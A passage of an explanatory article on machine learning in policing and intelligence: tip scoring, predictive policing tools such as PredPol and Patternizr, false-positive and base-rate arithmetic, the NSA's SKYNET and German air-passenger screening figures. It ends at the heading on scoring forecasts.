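# Machine learning for threat detection and crime prediction in policing: accuracy, errors and oversight

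## What police and intelligence agencies use machine learning for

In machine learning, a program derives rules for a decision from past examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Police forces and intelligence agencies use it to sort through more reports, recordings and records than their staff can review, and to choose where to send officers. Three uses directly concern threats and crime. Event detection flags that something has happened or is happening, such as a gunshot or a threat in a message. Crime forecasting estimates the chance that a crime will occur at a given place and time, or that a named person will commit or suffer one. Threat clustering groups crimes, people, accounts or reports that a model scores as connected. Agencies also use machine learning to translate, transcribe, match faces and do office work, and official counts of AI in policing include those uses.

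### One system for each task

The FBI's handling of tips from the public is an example of event detection. A program scores the summary of each phone call and the text of each electronic tip. According to the US Department of Justice's 2023 inventory of AI uses, the score estimates the probability that a tip has "lead value", for instance because it warrants a referral to another agency or contains a threat to life. According to an earlier inventory from the department, the highest-scoring tips go first in the queue for a person to check before anyone acts on them. The FBI receives so many social media posts that only those scoring above a set level reach a reviewer.

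Crime forecasting became widely known through PredPol, a commercial program that grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. A model first built to forecast earthquake aftershocks used records of past property crimes to mark boxes on a map, each roughly 500 feet across, where new crimes looked most likely. Patrol officers then spent time in those boxes. The premise is that crime clusters in a small number of places, according to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government. Forecasts about people take the form of a risk score. Chicago's police launched their Strategic Subject List in 2012 and gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of being party to violence, as either shooter or victim.

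The best-documented system for threat clustering is Patternizr, which the New York City Police Department built to find crimes by the same offender. An analyst picks one crime report, the software scores hundreds of thousands of others for similarity to it and returns a ranked list, and the analyst decides which crimes belong together. *NYPD's machine-learning software spots crime patterns* (Route Fifty, 2019) describes a case in which a robber threatened the victim with a needle, and the software found a similar threat in another precinct. Investigators linked the two robberies to two larcenies, and detectives arrested a suspect who later pleaded guilty to larceny and felony assault. The case shows what the tool is for, but it is one success that the department chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often the tool finds real patterns.

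In each of these systems, a person decides whether to act on the output, but how that person should use it is often unsettled. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, called this the "handoff problem" at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). Her example was an officer who has seen many forecasts for one part of town and starts going there out of habit, without a current forecast to justify it.

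### How a model learns, scores and raises an alert

The steps are easiest to follow in Patternizr, because its builders, Chohlas-Wood and Levine, published them in 2019 in *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*. Patternizr uses a supervised classifier, a model that learns from past cases that people have already labeled. Each case is a pair of crimes, and the label is whether the two belonged to one pattern. Chohlas-Wood and Levine had about 10,000 past patterns each for burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies, from 2006 to 2015. Some came from detectives' own work and others from arrests of one person for several crimes of the same type within two days.

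The builders then reduced each pair to a set of comparisons: how far apart the crimes were, how many days separated them, whether the weapon matched, how close the suspects' heights were, and whether both reports contained the same rare word. They left out the suspect's race. They also left out the precinct, because they wanted to find matches across precinct lines. They then trained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many small decision trees into one score, to find combinations of these comparisons that separated the linked pairs from the rest. The trained model can score new pairs that haven't been labeled as linked or unlinked.

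These models are trained on labels that record people's decisions, and they learn to reproduce those decisions. The FBI trained its tip model on complaint reviewers' past judgements, so a high score means that a tip resembles those that reviewers thought worth passing on, which is not quite the same as a tip about a real danger. Two burglaries by the same thief would count as unconnected in Patternizr's training data if neither a detective nor an arrest had linked them. Crime forecasting models have a similar limit because they learn from the crimes that victims reported or officers recorded.

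A score becomes an alert when it passes a threshold that people choose. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also sends reviewers more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Not every system needs a threshold. Analysts using Patternizr work down a ranked list and stop where they like, and a phone tip to the FBI with a low score waits longer in the queue. But the review team never sees social media posts that score below the FBI's threshold, so it can't notice when one of those scores is wrong.

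### Learned models, fixed rules and watchlists

Agencies apply the word AI to much software that does not learn from examples. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote, such as "flag every message containing the word *bomb*". Watchlist matching compares a name, a number plate or a face with a list that somebody compiled. Number plate cameras and live facial recognition can combine machine learning with watchlist matching. A learned model may read the plate or measure the face, but the system issues an alert only if the result matches an entry on the list. A better model can therefore reduce misreadings, but not errors caused by entries that should never have been on the list.

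Official definitions do not clearly separate these kinds of software. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, acknowledges in its factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) that there is no universal definition, and the government's own would cover almost any system that infers predictions or recommendations from its input. The 2023 American inventory lists the FBI's tip scoring alongside CopLink X, which searches around a billion documents from some 2,000 state and local agencies for associations between people and places. Another entry describes a tool that looks for confidential correspondence between lawyers and clients. Its summary describes a search for keywords that an operator types in, but its technical field refers to unsupervised machine learning, which finds structure in data without labelled examples. An outsider cannot easily tell from such entries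 what kind of system an agency has.

### The vocabulary of error

Suppose a police force receives 1,000 messages, 50 of which contain a real threat, and software flags 135 of the messages. These numbers are invented and are used only to define the terms.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

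The 95 harmless messages that the software flagged are false positives, or false alarms, and the 10 threats that it did not flag are false negatives, or misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that were flagged, 95 of 950, or 10 per cent. Recall is the share of real threats that were flagged, 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were real threats, 40 of 135, or about 30 per cent. The base rate is the share of all messages that are threats, here 50 of 1,000, or 5 per cent.

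The false positive rate and precision both describe false alarms, and people often confuse them. This imaginary system wrongly flags only one harmless message in ten, yet seven in ten of its alerts are wrong, and that share would rise if threats were rarer. Real base rates can be tiny. Chohlas-Wood and Levine reported that investigators had manually linked about 8 in every 100 million possible pairs of burglaries in New York's records. A plain "accuracy" figure is little help when base rates are low, since software that never flagged anything would be right about 95 per cent of the messages in the table and nearly all of the burglary pairs.

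Outside a test, nobody can fill in the whole table. Police learn something about the messages they follow up but almost nothing about the ones the software did not flag, so recall is much harder to measure than precision. Even following up an alert may not show whether it was correct. If officers go to the site of a reported gunshot and find neither a casing nor a witness, the alert is unconfirmed, and counting it as a false positive would assume that no shot was fired.

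### From hot spot maps to data platforms

Crime forecasting grew out of the hot spot map, which plots past crimes so that commanders can send patrols where they cluster. In the late 2000s William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009. In 2011 it backed working programmes in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, and had the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluate them. RAND's 2013 reference guide divided the methods into those that forecast where and when crimes will occur, those that forecast who will offend, those that forecast who will become a victim, and those that try to identify who committed a past crime.

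Commercial products spread during the same years. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, became the most widely used forecasting software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute. Risk terrain modelling, a more open method, uses features of the surroundings such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can mark a place as risky before anyone has recorded a crime there. Several prominent customers then withdrew. Chicago ended its list in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and now sells forecasting as part of a larger suite.

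The R Street Institute concludes that stand-alone predictive policing "has largely receded" and that police technology companies now sell "data fusion" and "real-time intelligence". At the National Academies workshop, Joh likewise expected a single privately built platform to combine forecasts with video analysis, number plate readers, gunshot detection and social media monitoring. That seems right about the products, but governments are still pursuing forecasting. National Technology News' *UK government to use AI to predict crime before it happens* reported that British ministers are paying for a national crime map, with £4 million for prototypes due by April 2026 and a working system planned for 2030. In September 2026, according to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the American outlet 404 Media revealed that the US Border Patrol runs secretive predictive units. The units analyse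 financial activity and other data and send the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

The newest tools are language models, which read and write ordinary text. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, uses one to write a short summary of each tip that arrives through its website, according to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The data analysis company Palantir supplies technology for tip processing at DHS, ICE's parent department. FedScoop, a trade outlet on government technology, noted that Palantir first appeared in the department's inventories in the 2025 edition. British investigators may follow. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with Palantir for analysing data from mobile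 phones.

The FBI now uses language tools alongside its older system for scoring tips. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes the bureau's director on software that transcribes calls, drafts a summary of the threat and compares it with other open cases, while every tip still receives a lead value. Patel also wrote, incorrectly, that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived. The Justice Department already listed the tip-scoring program as operational in 2023.

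### How widely agencies use these tools

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which is the closest available thing to a full count. DHS listed 238 uses for 2025. Law enforcement was the largest category with 86, including 49 at Customs and Border Protection and 29 at ICE, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department classed 35 of the 86 as "high-impact", a federal term for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

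According to Weslan Hansen of the trade outlet MeriTalk, the Justice Department listed 315 uses of AI for 2025, of which 188 were active, and law enforcement made up about 62 per cent of those deployed. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reported that the department rated 114 uses as high-impact. The department's forecasting tools mostly assess prisoners' risk of misconduct or reoffending, though the federal firearms bureau also uses machine learning to pick out "atypical" airline journeys.

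These lists have grown partly because agencies are reporting more of their uses. The Justice Department's total rose from 15 entries in 2023 to 241 in 2024, which the department's *AI Inventory* page attributes to both new uses and a fuller survey of all 42 of its components. The FBI had 50 entries in the 2025 inventory, up from 19, and in August 2026 its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, spoke of "139 approved use cases". FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) compared the two figures, but they differ in scope because the inventory covered the year before and approved uses are not necessarily deployed. An FBI spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next edition. Even so, for most of a year the public list covered well under half of the uses the bureau had approved.

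In its AI inventory, the Justice Department merges some tools used by several of its offices into single entries, withholds details it considers sensitive for law enforcement, and often does not name vendors. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) pointed out that the FBI gave 2025 as the deployment date for three facial recognition tools, despite reports that it had used the technology for years. At DHS, the inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. Critics cited in Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* want the Justice Department to publish training data, test results and error rates, which matter more for judging a detector than the number of entries.

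The inventories also leave out local police, who were the main buyers of PredPol and ShotSpotter. ShotSpotter appears in the 2023 list only because federal firearms agents have access to systems that cities manage. The rules exempt national security systems too, so the public can't see most of what the intelligence agencies run.

Britain has no official count yet of the police forces that use predictive tools. Amnesty International UK, which campaigns for a ban, found in February 2025 that at least 33 forces had used predictive or profiling tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. Its count includes databases of suspected gang members as well as statistical models, and past trials as well as daily use, so it shows how many forces have tried such methods, not how many rely on machine learning now. Avon and Somerset Police made the most extensive use of them. The force built dozens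 of models over a decade, according to the civil liberties group Liberty, whose journalists reported with *WIRED* that data on more than 90 per cent of Bristol's population had gone into models that produced risk scores.

The government has since launched a national body, PoliceAI, on 10 June 2026 to test AI tools and spread them across the 43 forces of England and Wales. It grew out of the AI team described in the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, has about 50 staff and sits within the College of Policing, the profession's standards body. Its budget is £75 million over three years. A figure of £115 million also circulates because Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) attributed the whole sum to the centre in January, although it also pays for redaction software, office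 automation and facial recognition units.

PoliceAI's first-year priorities do not include forecasting. The launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promises a public registry of the AI that forces use and pilots, in up to ten forces, of tools that sort and summarise digital evidence. The centre will not decide whether a tool is ethical to use, and chief officers remain responsible for what their forces deploy. On 25 November 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry with a call for evidence on whether police technology, including AI, is delivering the benefits that ministers expect (*New inquiry*, 2026). Submissions close on 3 February 2027.

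## Why searching for rare threats produces many false alarms

In the invented example of 1,000 messages, one in twenty was a real threat, and seven in ten alerts were wrong. Terrorist plotters are far rarer than that among airline passengers or phone users, so nearly all alerts can be wrong even if the software is rarely wrong about any one person. This is true whether the alerts come from learned models, fixed rules or human guards.

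### From error rates to precision

Take a population of N people with base rate b, and software with recall r and false positive rate f. The population contains N × b real cases. The software flags a share r of them, which gives N × b × r right alerts. The other N × (1 − b) people are harmless, and the software flags a share f of them, which gives N × (1 − b) × f wrong alerts. Dividing the right alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

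precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a threat triggers an alert into the chance that an alert reflects a threat.

Suppose an agency scans 10 million people, 100 of whom are plotting an attack, with software that has a recall of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The software flags 99 of the 100 plotters. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 people, which is about 10,000. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 people flagged are therefore plotters, a precision of just under 1 per cent. An alert still raises the chance that a given person is a plotter from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. But an officer who hears "99 per cent" and assumes that a flagged person is almost certainly a plotter overestimates that chance about a hundredfold.

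Better recall would hardly help here, because the software misses only one plotter. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise precision to about 9 per cent. As a rule of thumb, software with high recall needs a false positive rate about as low as the base rate before half its alerts are correct. Here, that means one false alert per 100,000 harmless people.

The claim that a system is "99% accurate" leaves most of this out. It can mean that 99 per cent of all decisions are correct, a measure with the same weakness as in the messages example. Software that never flagged anybody would score 99.999 per cent here, better than the 99.9 per cent of the software above. The claim can also mean that the system is right about 99 per cent of terrorists and 99 per cent of everyone else. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, gives an example of this second meaning for a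 city of one million inhabitants with 100 terrorists. The system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 law-abiding people, so precision is again about 1 per cent. The false positive rate is ten times higher than in the first example, but terrorists are ten times as common, and the two changes cancel out.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate, based on real passenger numbers, that screening with 99.9 per cent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 air passengers a year in the European Union. It adds that removing bias from such a system could spread the false alarms more evenly across groups of passengers, but there would still be a great many.

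### What moving the threshold does

If 10,000 false alarms are too many, an agency can raise the threshold. The table shows three thresholds for the same 10 million people and 100 plotters. The error rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
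| Middle | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The high threshold gives the most believable alerts and misses half the plotters. Which setting is best depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the chance that a particular person is a plotter, flagging that person is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the agency should flag everyone for whom

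p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should flag anyone whose chance of being a plotter is above about 0.1 per cent. So a precision of 1 per cent does not by itself mean the threshold is badly set.

Average precision can mislead an agency choosing a threshold, because the choice depends on the extra alerts that a lower threshold adds. At the low threshold, the agency has about 100 false alarms for each plotter found. But lowering the threshold from middle to low finds only 19 more plotters and adds 9,000 false alarms, or about 470 for each additional plotter. The change is worth making only if a miss is at least 470 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true if a false alarm takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, but it is much harder to defend if a false alarm means an arrest.

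The two costs also fall on different people, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Wernick and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland to find out what the public would accept. Respondents would tolerate a false positive rate of 14.7 per cent in air travel and 9.7 per cent in sea travel, although the consequences for a wrongly flagged passenger were the same in both. At the air travel rate, nearly 1.5 million out of 10 million passengers would be wrongly flagged. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain the result, but they also ask whether people can properly weigh harms that happen to others. That doubt seems a good reason not to set a threshold by opinion poll.

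### SKYNET and the couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and made calls like the couriers of al-Qaeda's leaders. It is one of the few intelligence systems whose error rates are public, because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides about it. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes a test using seven phones that analysts attributed to known couriers. The analysts trained a model on six of the phones, checked whether it could pick out the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and repeated this for each courier. They assumed that all the random phones belonged to harmless people, which is a reasonable approximation when couriers are so rare.

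The model could use about 80 measurements of how each phone moved and communicated. A simple detector, which compared each phone with the average courier, wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless phones when set to find half the couriers. A random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent when set to find the same share. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, though the model still missed half the couriers.

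The program scored about 55 million phones. At a threshold that caught half the couriers, the weaker model (false positive rate 0.18 per cent) would flag 99,000 harmless phones and the better model (0.008 per cent) would flag 4,400. The number of couriers is not public. If there were 100, the better model would produce 50 correct alerts and 4,400 false ones, a precision of about 1 per cent. The weaker model's precision would be about 0.05 per cent.

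Even these rates are uncertain because they rest on so few cases. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008 per cent amounts to eight phones. With only seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer moves recall by 14 percentage points. The model with the extra training data also did slightly worse than its predecessor on another measure in the slides, which scores how near the top of the ranking the held-out courier appears. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, says that the random forest is a good algorithm but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he also calls the assessment worthless if the NSA used the same records to train the model and to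 test it. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training data, so this second objection does not seem to apply to the seven couriers, although there were still too few of them.

The NSA analysts also used the model to rank all 55 million phones. The agency already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included 0.64 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result shows that the model found something other than noise, but it measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, which could be wrong.

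The analysts attributed the highest-scoring phone that travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. They labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (*U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member*, 2015). He already had a number on a terrorism watchlist, so the NSA's measure would count him as a success for the model. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) observes that he certainly was "linked" to al-Qaeda, as a reporter on that beat has to be. Phone records can hardly distinguish that kind of link from membership.

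In early 2016, after an article in Ars Technica, critics connected these error rates with American drone strikes in Pakistan and suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Hosni and Vulpiani, discussing this concern, note that a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good in a spam filter. They are right that the same rate can be excellent for one purpose and terrible for another. However, the slides contain no evidence that a high score led to a drone strike. Popular Science puts the number of people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994 and infers that the government was not treating every match as a threat.

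Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* finds it unlikely that the program chose targets alone and much more likely that it was one of several sources of intelligence. The other deck that Snowden leaked, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), supports that reading because it includes a stage of "analytic triage" and a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. This counters the claim that 99,000 people were marked for death, but it doesn't show that the checks were good. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results. The Just Security article also warns that states put far more effort into finding targets than into verifying that somebody is a civilian, so a score could influence decisions more than anyone intended.

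### What happens to the hits on German air passengers

Germany publishes what happens after its software flags an airline passenger. Intelligence agencies almost never publish this kind of information. Airlines send passenger name records, the data collected when someone books a flight, to a unit of the Federal Criminal Police Office. *Umsetzung des Urteils des Europäischen Gerichtshofs zur Anwendung der Flugpassagierdaten-Richtlinie in Deutschland*, the government's August 2022 answer to questions in the Bundestag, describes two checks that the unit's software runs on these records. Database matching compares them with the German police's information system and its European counterpart, the Schengen Information System. Pattern matching compares them with combinations of criteria that police or customs officers have written from what they know of offenders' methods. Some criteria count towards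 suspicion and others against it.

Database matching looks for people and documents already on a list, while pattern matching looks for people nobody has yet identified. Neither is machine learning, if that means a model trained on labelled cases, and the EU's highest court has largely ruled out self-learning systems for this task. The figures are still useful because the arithmetic of false alarms is the same for machine learning.

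| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records processed | 453.7 million | 548.0 million | 627.9 million |
| Passengers (frequent flyers counted repeatedly) | 125.7 million | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Database matches | 377,363 hits | 207,409 cases | 242,427 cases |
| Pattern matches | 6,415 hits | 6,831 cases | 4,615 cases |
| Passed on after human review | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
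| Passengers found who matched an arrest alert | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

The government gave these numbers in answers to the Left party. The numbers for 2023 are in the Bundestag's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, those for 2024 are in its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), and those for 2025 are in its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

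The unit for counting database matches changed after 2023. The 2023 figure is for single hits, while the later figures are for cases, and one case can combine several hits on the same passenger and flight. The drop in matches after 2023 therefore can't show that the software improved, and neither can the rise in the share confirmed on review, from 18 per cent in 2023 to 42 per cent in 2024.

Earlier figures suggest an improvement from a very poor start. A Bundestag paper quotes a press report of April 2019 that 99.7 per cent of the first 94,098 hits were unusable. According to *EU PNR Directive* (2022), a news article based on interior ministry figures, reviewers discarded about 98 per cent of hits in 2019, 93 per cent in 2020 and 88 per cent in 2021. Typical causes of false hits were similar spellings of a name, missing dates of birth and, in the past, trouble transcribing names from other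 writing systems. These errors are easier to fix than a model's errors about a person's character or intent.

In 2024 the reviewers rejected about 124,000 of the 214,000 cases, or one for every 1,240 passengers. If all of those were errors, the false positive rate was about 0.08 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent in the worked example. Yet reviewers accepted 42 per cent of the cases, while precision in the example was 1 per cent, because the base rate was higher in the German screening. It mostly looks for listed people and documents, and reviewers accepted a match for roughly one passenger in 1,700, whereas the example had one plotter in 100,000 people. The 42 per cent only approximates precision, because reviewers may accept some wrong matches and may also reject some correct ones, since they have had to consider since 2023 whether an offence is connected with air travel.

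### Why arrests are a poor measure

Critics usually compare the number of arrests with the number of passenger records. For 2024, heise online's *BKA* found a very low success rate, with about three arrests per million records. The members of parliament who requested the figures see no security gain proportionate to the effort. But airlines send several records per passenger, and most passengers gave no reason for arrest. The ratio is relevant to whether the system is worth its cost and its intrusion on travellers, but it is a poor measure of whether hits were correct.

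Most correct hits should not lead to an arrest. In 2024 officers met 10,426 passengers, counted by alert, whose identity matched that of a wanted person. Only 1,525 of those alerts were for an arrest. The others were for establishing where someone lived (2,233), watching or checking the person covertly (2,363), carrying out an open check (3,908) or refusing entry (397). A covert check that ended in an arrest would have failed. Of the 89,982 cases passed on, a further 67,059 concerned objects, such as documents, and the government has not evaluated their outcomes. Officers can also act on a correct hit and find nobody, because some passengers book a flight and never board it.

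In 2025, officers acted on 12,819 alerts about people, and 76,204 of the forwarded cases concerned objects. The Bundestag paper reports that 1,556 passengers matched an arrest alert and that the federal police made 982 arrests on entry to the country. The figure of 1,556 is comparable to the 2024 figure of 1,525. The government's count of arrests on flights within the EU looks doubtful, because the government reported 616 for both 2023 and 2024, then said for 2025 that it keeps no statistics on such arrests at entry.

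An arrest can also make the system look better than it is. It confirms that a traveller was the person named in a warrant, but not that the person was a terrorist, and a border guard might have caught the same traveller with an ordinary passport check. Of the 8,844 alerts for 2021 that the government sorted by type of offence, 7,804 fell into a general category for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Supporters can fairly say that the system finds thousands of wanted people, but the figures offer much less support for the claim that it discovers unknown terrorists.

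The published results give the least information about pattern matching, which performs that second task. Patterns produced about 3 per cent of the cases in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025. By October 2025 there were 83 in use, 53 from the federal police, 27 from customs and three from the Federal Criminal Police Office. They are evidently narrow, because even if every pattern match in 2024 had been wrong, the false positive rate would have been only about 0.004 per cent of passengers. But the government doesn't report how many pattern matches were upheld on review or led to anything, so nobody outside government can calculate their precision.

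### When the argument is weaker

The base rate argument shows that a single test applied to everyone gives a poor reason to act against anyone when the threat is rare. It does not prove that searching for rare threats is hopeless, as people sometimes conclude. Agencies have some ways to reduce the problem.

One way to reduce false alarms is to have analysts check everyone the system flags. Suppose they examine the 10,099 people flagged in the worked example and recognise 90 per cent of the plotters while wrongly suspecting 1 per cent of the others. About 89 plotters and 100 harmless people remain, and precision rises from 1 per cent to 47 per cent. However, the analysts miss another ten plotters and look into the lives of some 10,000 people. The workload need not be prohibitive. The German unit had about 100 filled posts in June 2026, or roughly 2,500 cases per post for a year like 2025,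 on top of its other duties.

This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, but often it doesn't. The triage steps in the second SKYNET deck include examining a phone's travel routes, its contacts and the other phones present at its meeting places. A reporter who regularly meets militants would look suspicious on all of these, because they draw on the same sort of data as the original score. The analyst would learn more by calling his employer. In passenger screening, Wernick and colleagues note that results that a person has verified may still contain false positives. They criticise the EU court for relying on human review without addressing the base rate.

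Agencies can also search a smaller group in which the threat is more common. If earlier evidence narrows the 10 million people to 10,000 who include 50 of the plotters, the same software flags about 50 plotters and 10 others, and precision is 83 per cent. However, the software will never find the other 50 plotters, because they are outside the search. The false positive rate may also rise, because people in a narrower group tend to resemble the target more closely. The NSA analysts' simple detector did much worse once they compared couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan that had not left the region. An error rate measured on the general public is therefore a poor guide to performance among, say, people who regularly cross a border.

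Follow-up may take so little effort that low precision does little harm. A false alarm that moves a tip to the FBI up a queue takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A German officer who checks a traveller's document can often settle the matter on the spot. The harm to the traveller is harder to judge, particularly for covert checks, because people who never learn that they were flagged have no chance to correct the mistake. EU law also allows authorities to keep their screening methods secret, and Finland treats the detailed workings of its software as secret, so a passenger there can ask what data the police hold but not how the system reached its result.

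## How crime forecasts are built and how they score on past records

Like passenger screening, forecasting where crime will occur produces false alarms because it looks for something rare. Even in a violent city, most blocks have no crime on most nights. The number of false alarms depends on the size of the areas on the map, the length of the forecast period and the rule for counting a forecast as correct. Developers choose all three, and their choices can make the same model look excellent or useless.

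### How the main methods work

A hot spot map is the simplest forecast. The software puts a small, smooth hill of risk on the map at the site of each recorded crime and adds the hills together, so nearby crimes form a peak. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The software then divides the map into a grid, ranks the cells by height and marks as many of the top cells as the force can patrol. The analyst chooses how wide the hills are and how many months of records to use. Joshi, D’Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, cite research showing that hot spots appear and fade but tend to return to the same places, which supports using a map of past crimes to forecast where future ones will happen. They add that a map that ignores dates can miss seasonal patterns.

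PredPol's model gives recent crimes more weight, because burglars often return to a house or its neighbours soon after a first break-in. In 2011 Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, applied the earthquake aftershock model to residential burglaries. In a self-exciting point process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The simplified version from Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, treats each box on the map separately:

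λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t, and μₙ is the box's constant background rate. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, and tᵢ is the day of crime i. Each crime initially raises the expected rate by θω, and this increase fades exponentially at rate ω, so follow-on crimes come an average of 1/ω days later. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.

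Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, and one 20 days ago adds about 0.003. The total is 0.041 burglaries a day, about twice the background rate. The box may rank near the top of the city's list, but the chance of a burglary there tomorrow is only about 4 per cent.

The software has to estimate which burglaries set off which others, because police records don't show this. It starts with rough values for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate, for each past crime, the probability that it was a background event and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats the two steps until the values settle. Each day it ranks the boxes by λ. In an early field test in Santa Cruz, California, the program flagged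 ten 150-metre squares for each of three types of crime, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation.

Crimes at a permanently risky place can look like a chain of linked crimes in these estimates. If a bar attracts thieves every weekend, its block will have crimes close together in time even though none caused the next. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) warns that leaving out features of a place, such as the bar, may have distorted earlier published results, and proposes a model that combines these features with the fading effect of past crimes.

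Risk terrain modelling uses a regression, a formula that weights each of those features by how strongly it goes with past crime. If cells near a bar have twice the usual number of assaults and cells with a vacant lot have 1.5 times the usual number, the model gives a cell with both three times the usual risk. Past crimes are used only to set the weights, so a burglary last night doesn't change a cell's score. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a random forest was more accurate because it handled combinations of features better.

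The features can suggest remedies other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and a local housing organisation used the analysis to choose which lots to build on. The maps can be awkward to use for patrols. The crime analyst Andrew Wheeler mapped the same Los Angeles data with both methods and found that the risk terrain map showed scattered specks of high risk, while the kernel density map showed continuous areas. He suggests that a police force might reasonably accept a map that captures somewhat fewer crimes if its high-risk areas are easier to patrol.

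The newest models treat forecasting as classification, predicting whether or not a cell will have at least one crime in the next period. Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025), in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, divided Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia into cells of 0.2 square kilometres and each day into two halves. For each cell and half-day they gave the model 39 inputs: one for crime, 12 for how many people were around and 26 for the residents' social and economic circumstances. Their neural network, a type first built to forecast rain from radar images, processes the past 14 days as a sequence of images and estimates the probability of a crime in each cell over the next 12 hours. It flags a cell if that probability is above 50 per cent.

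### Scoring a forecast

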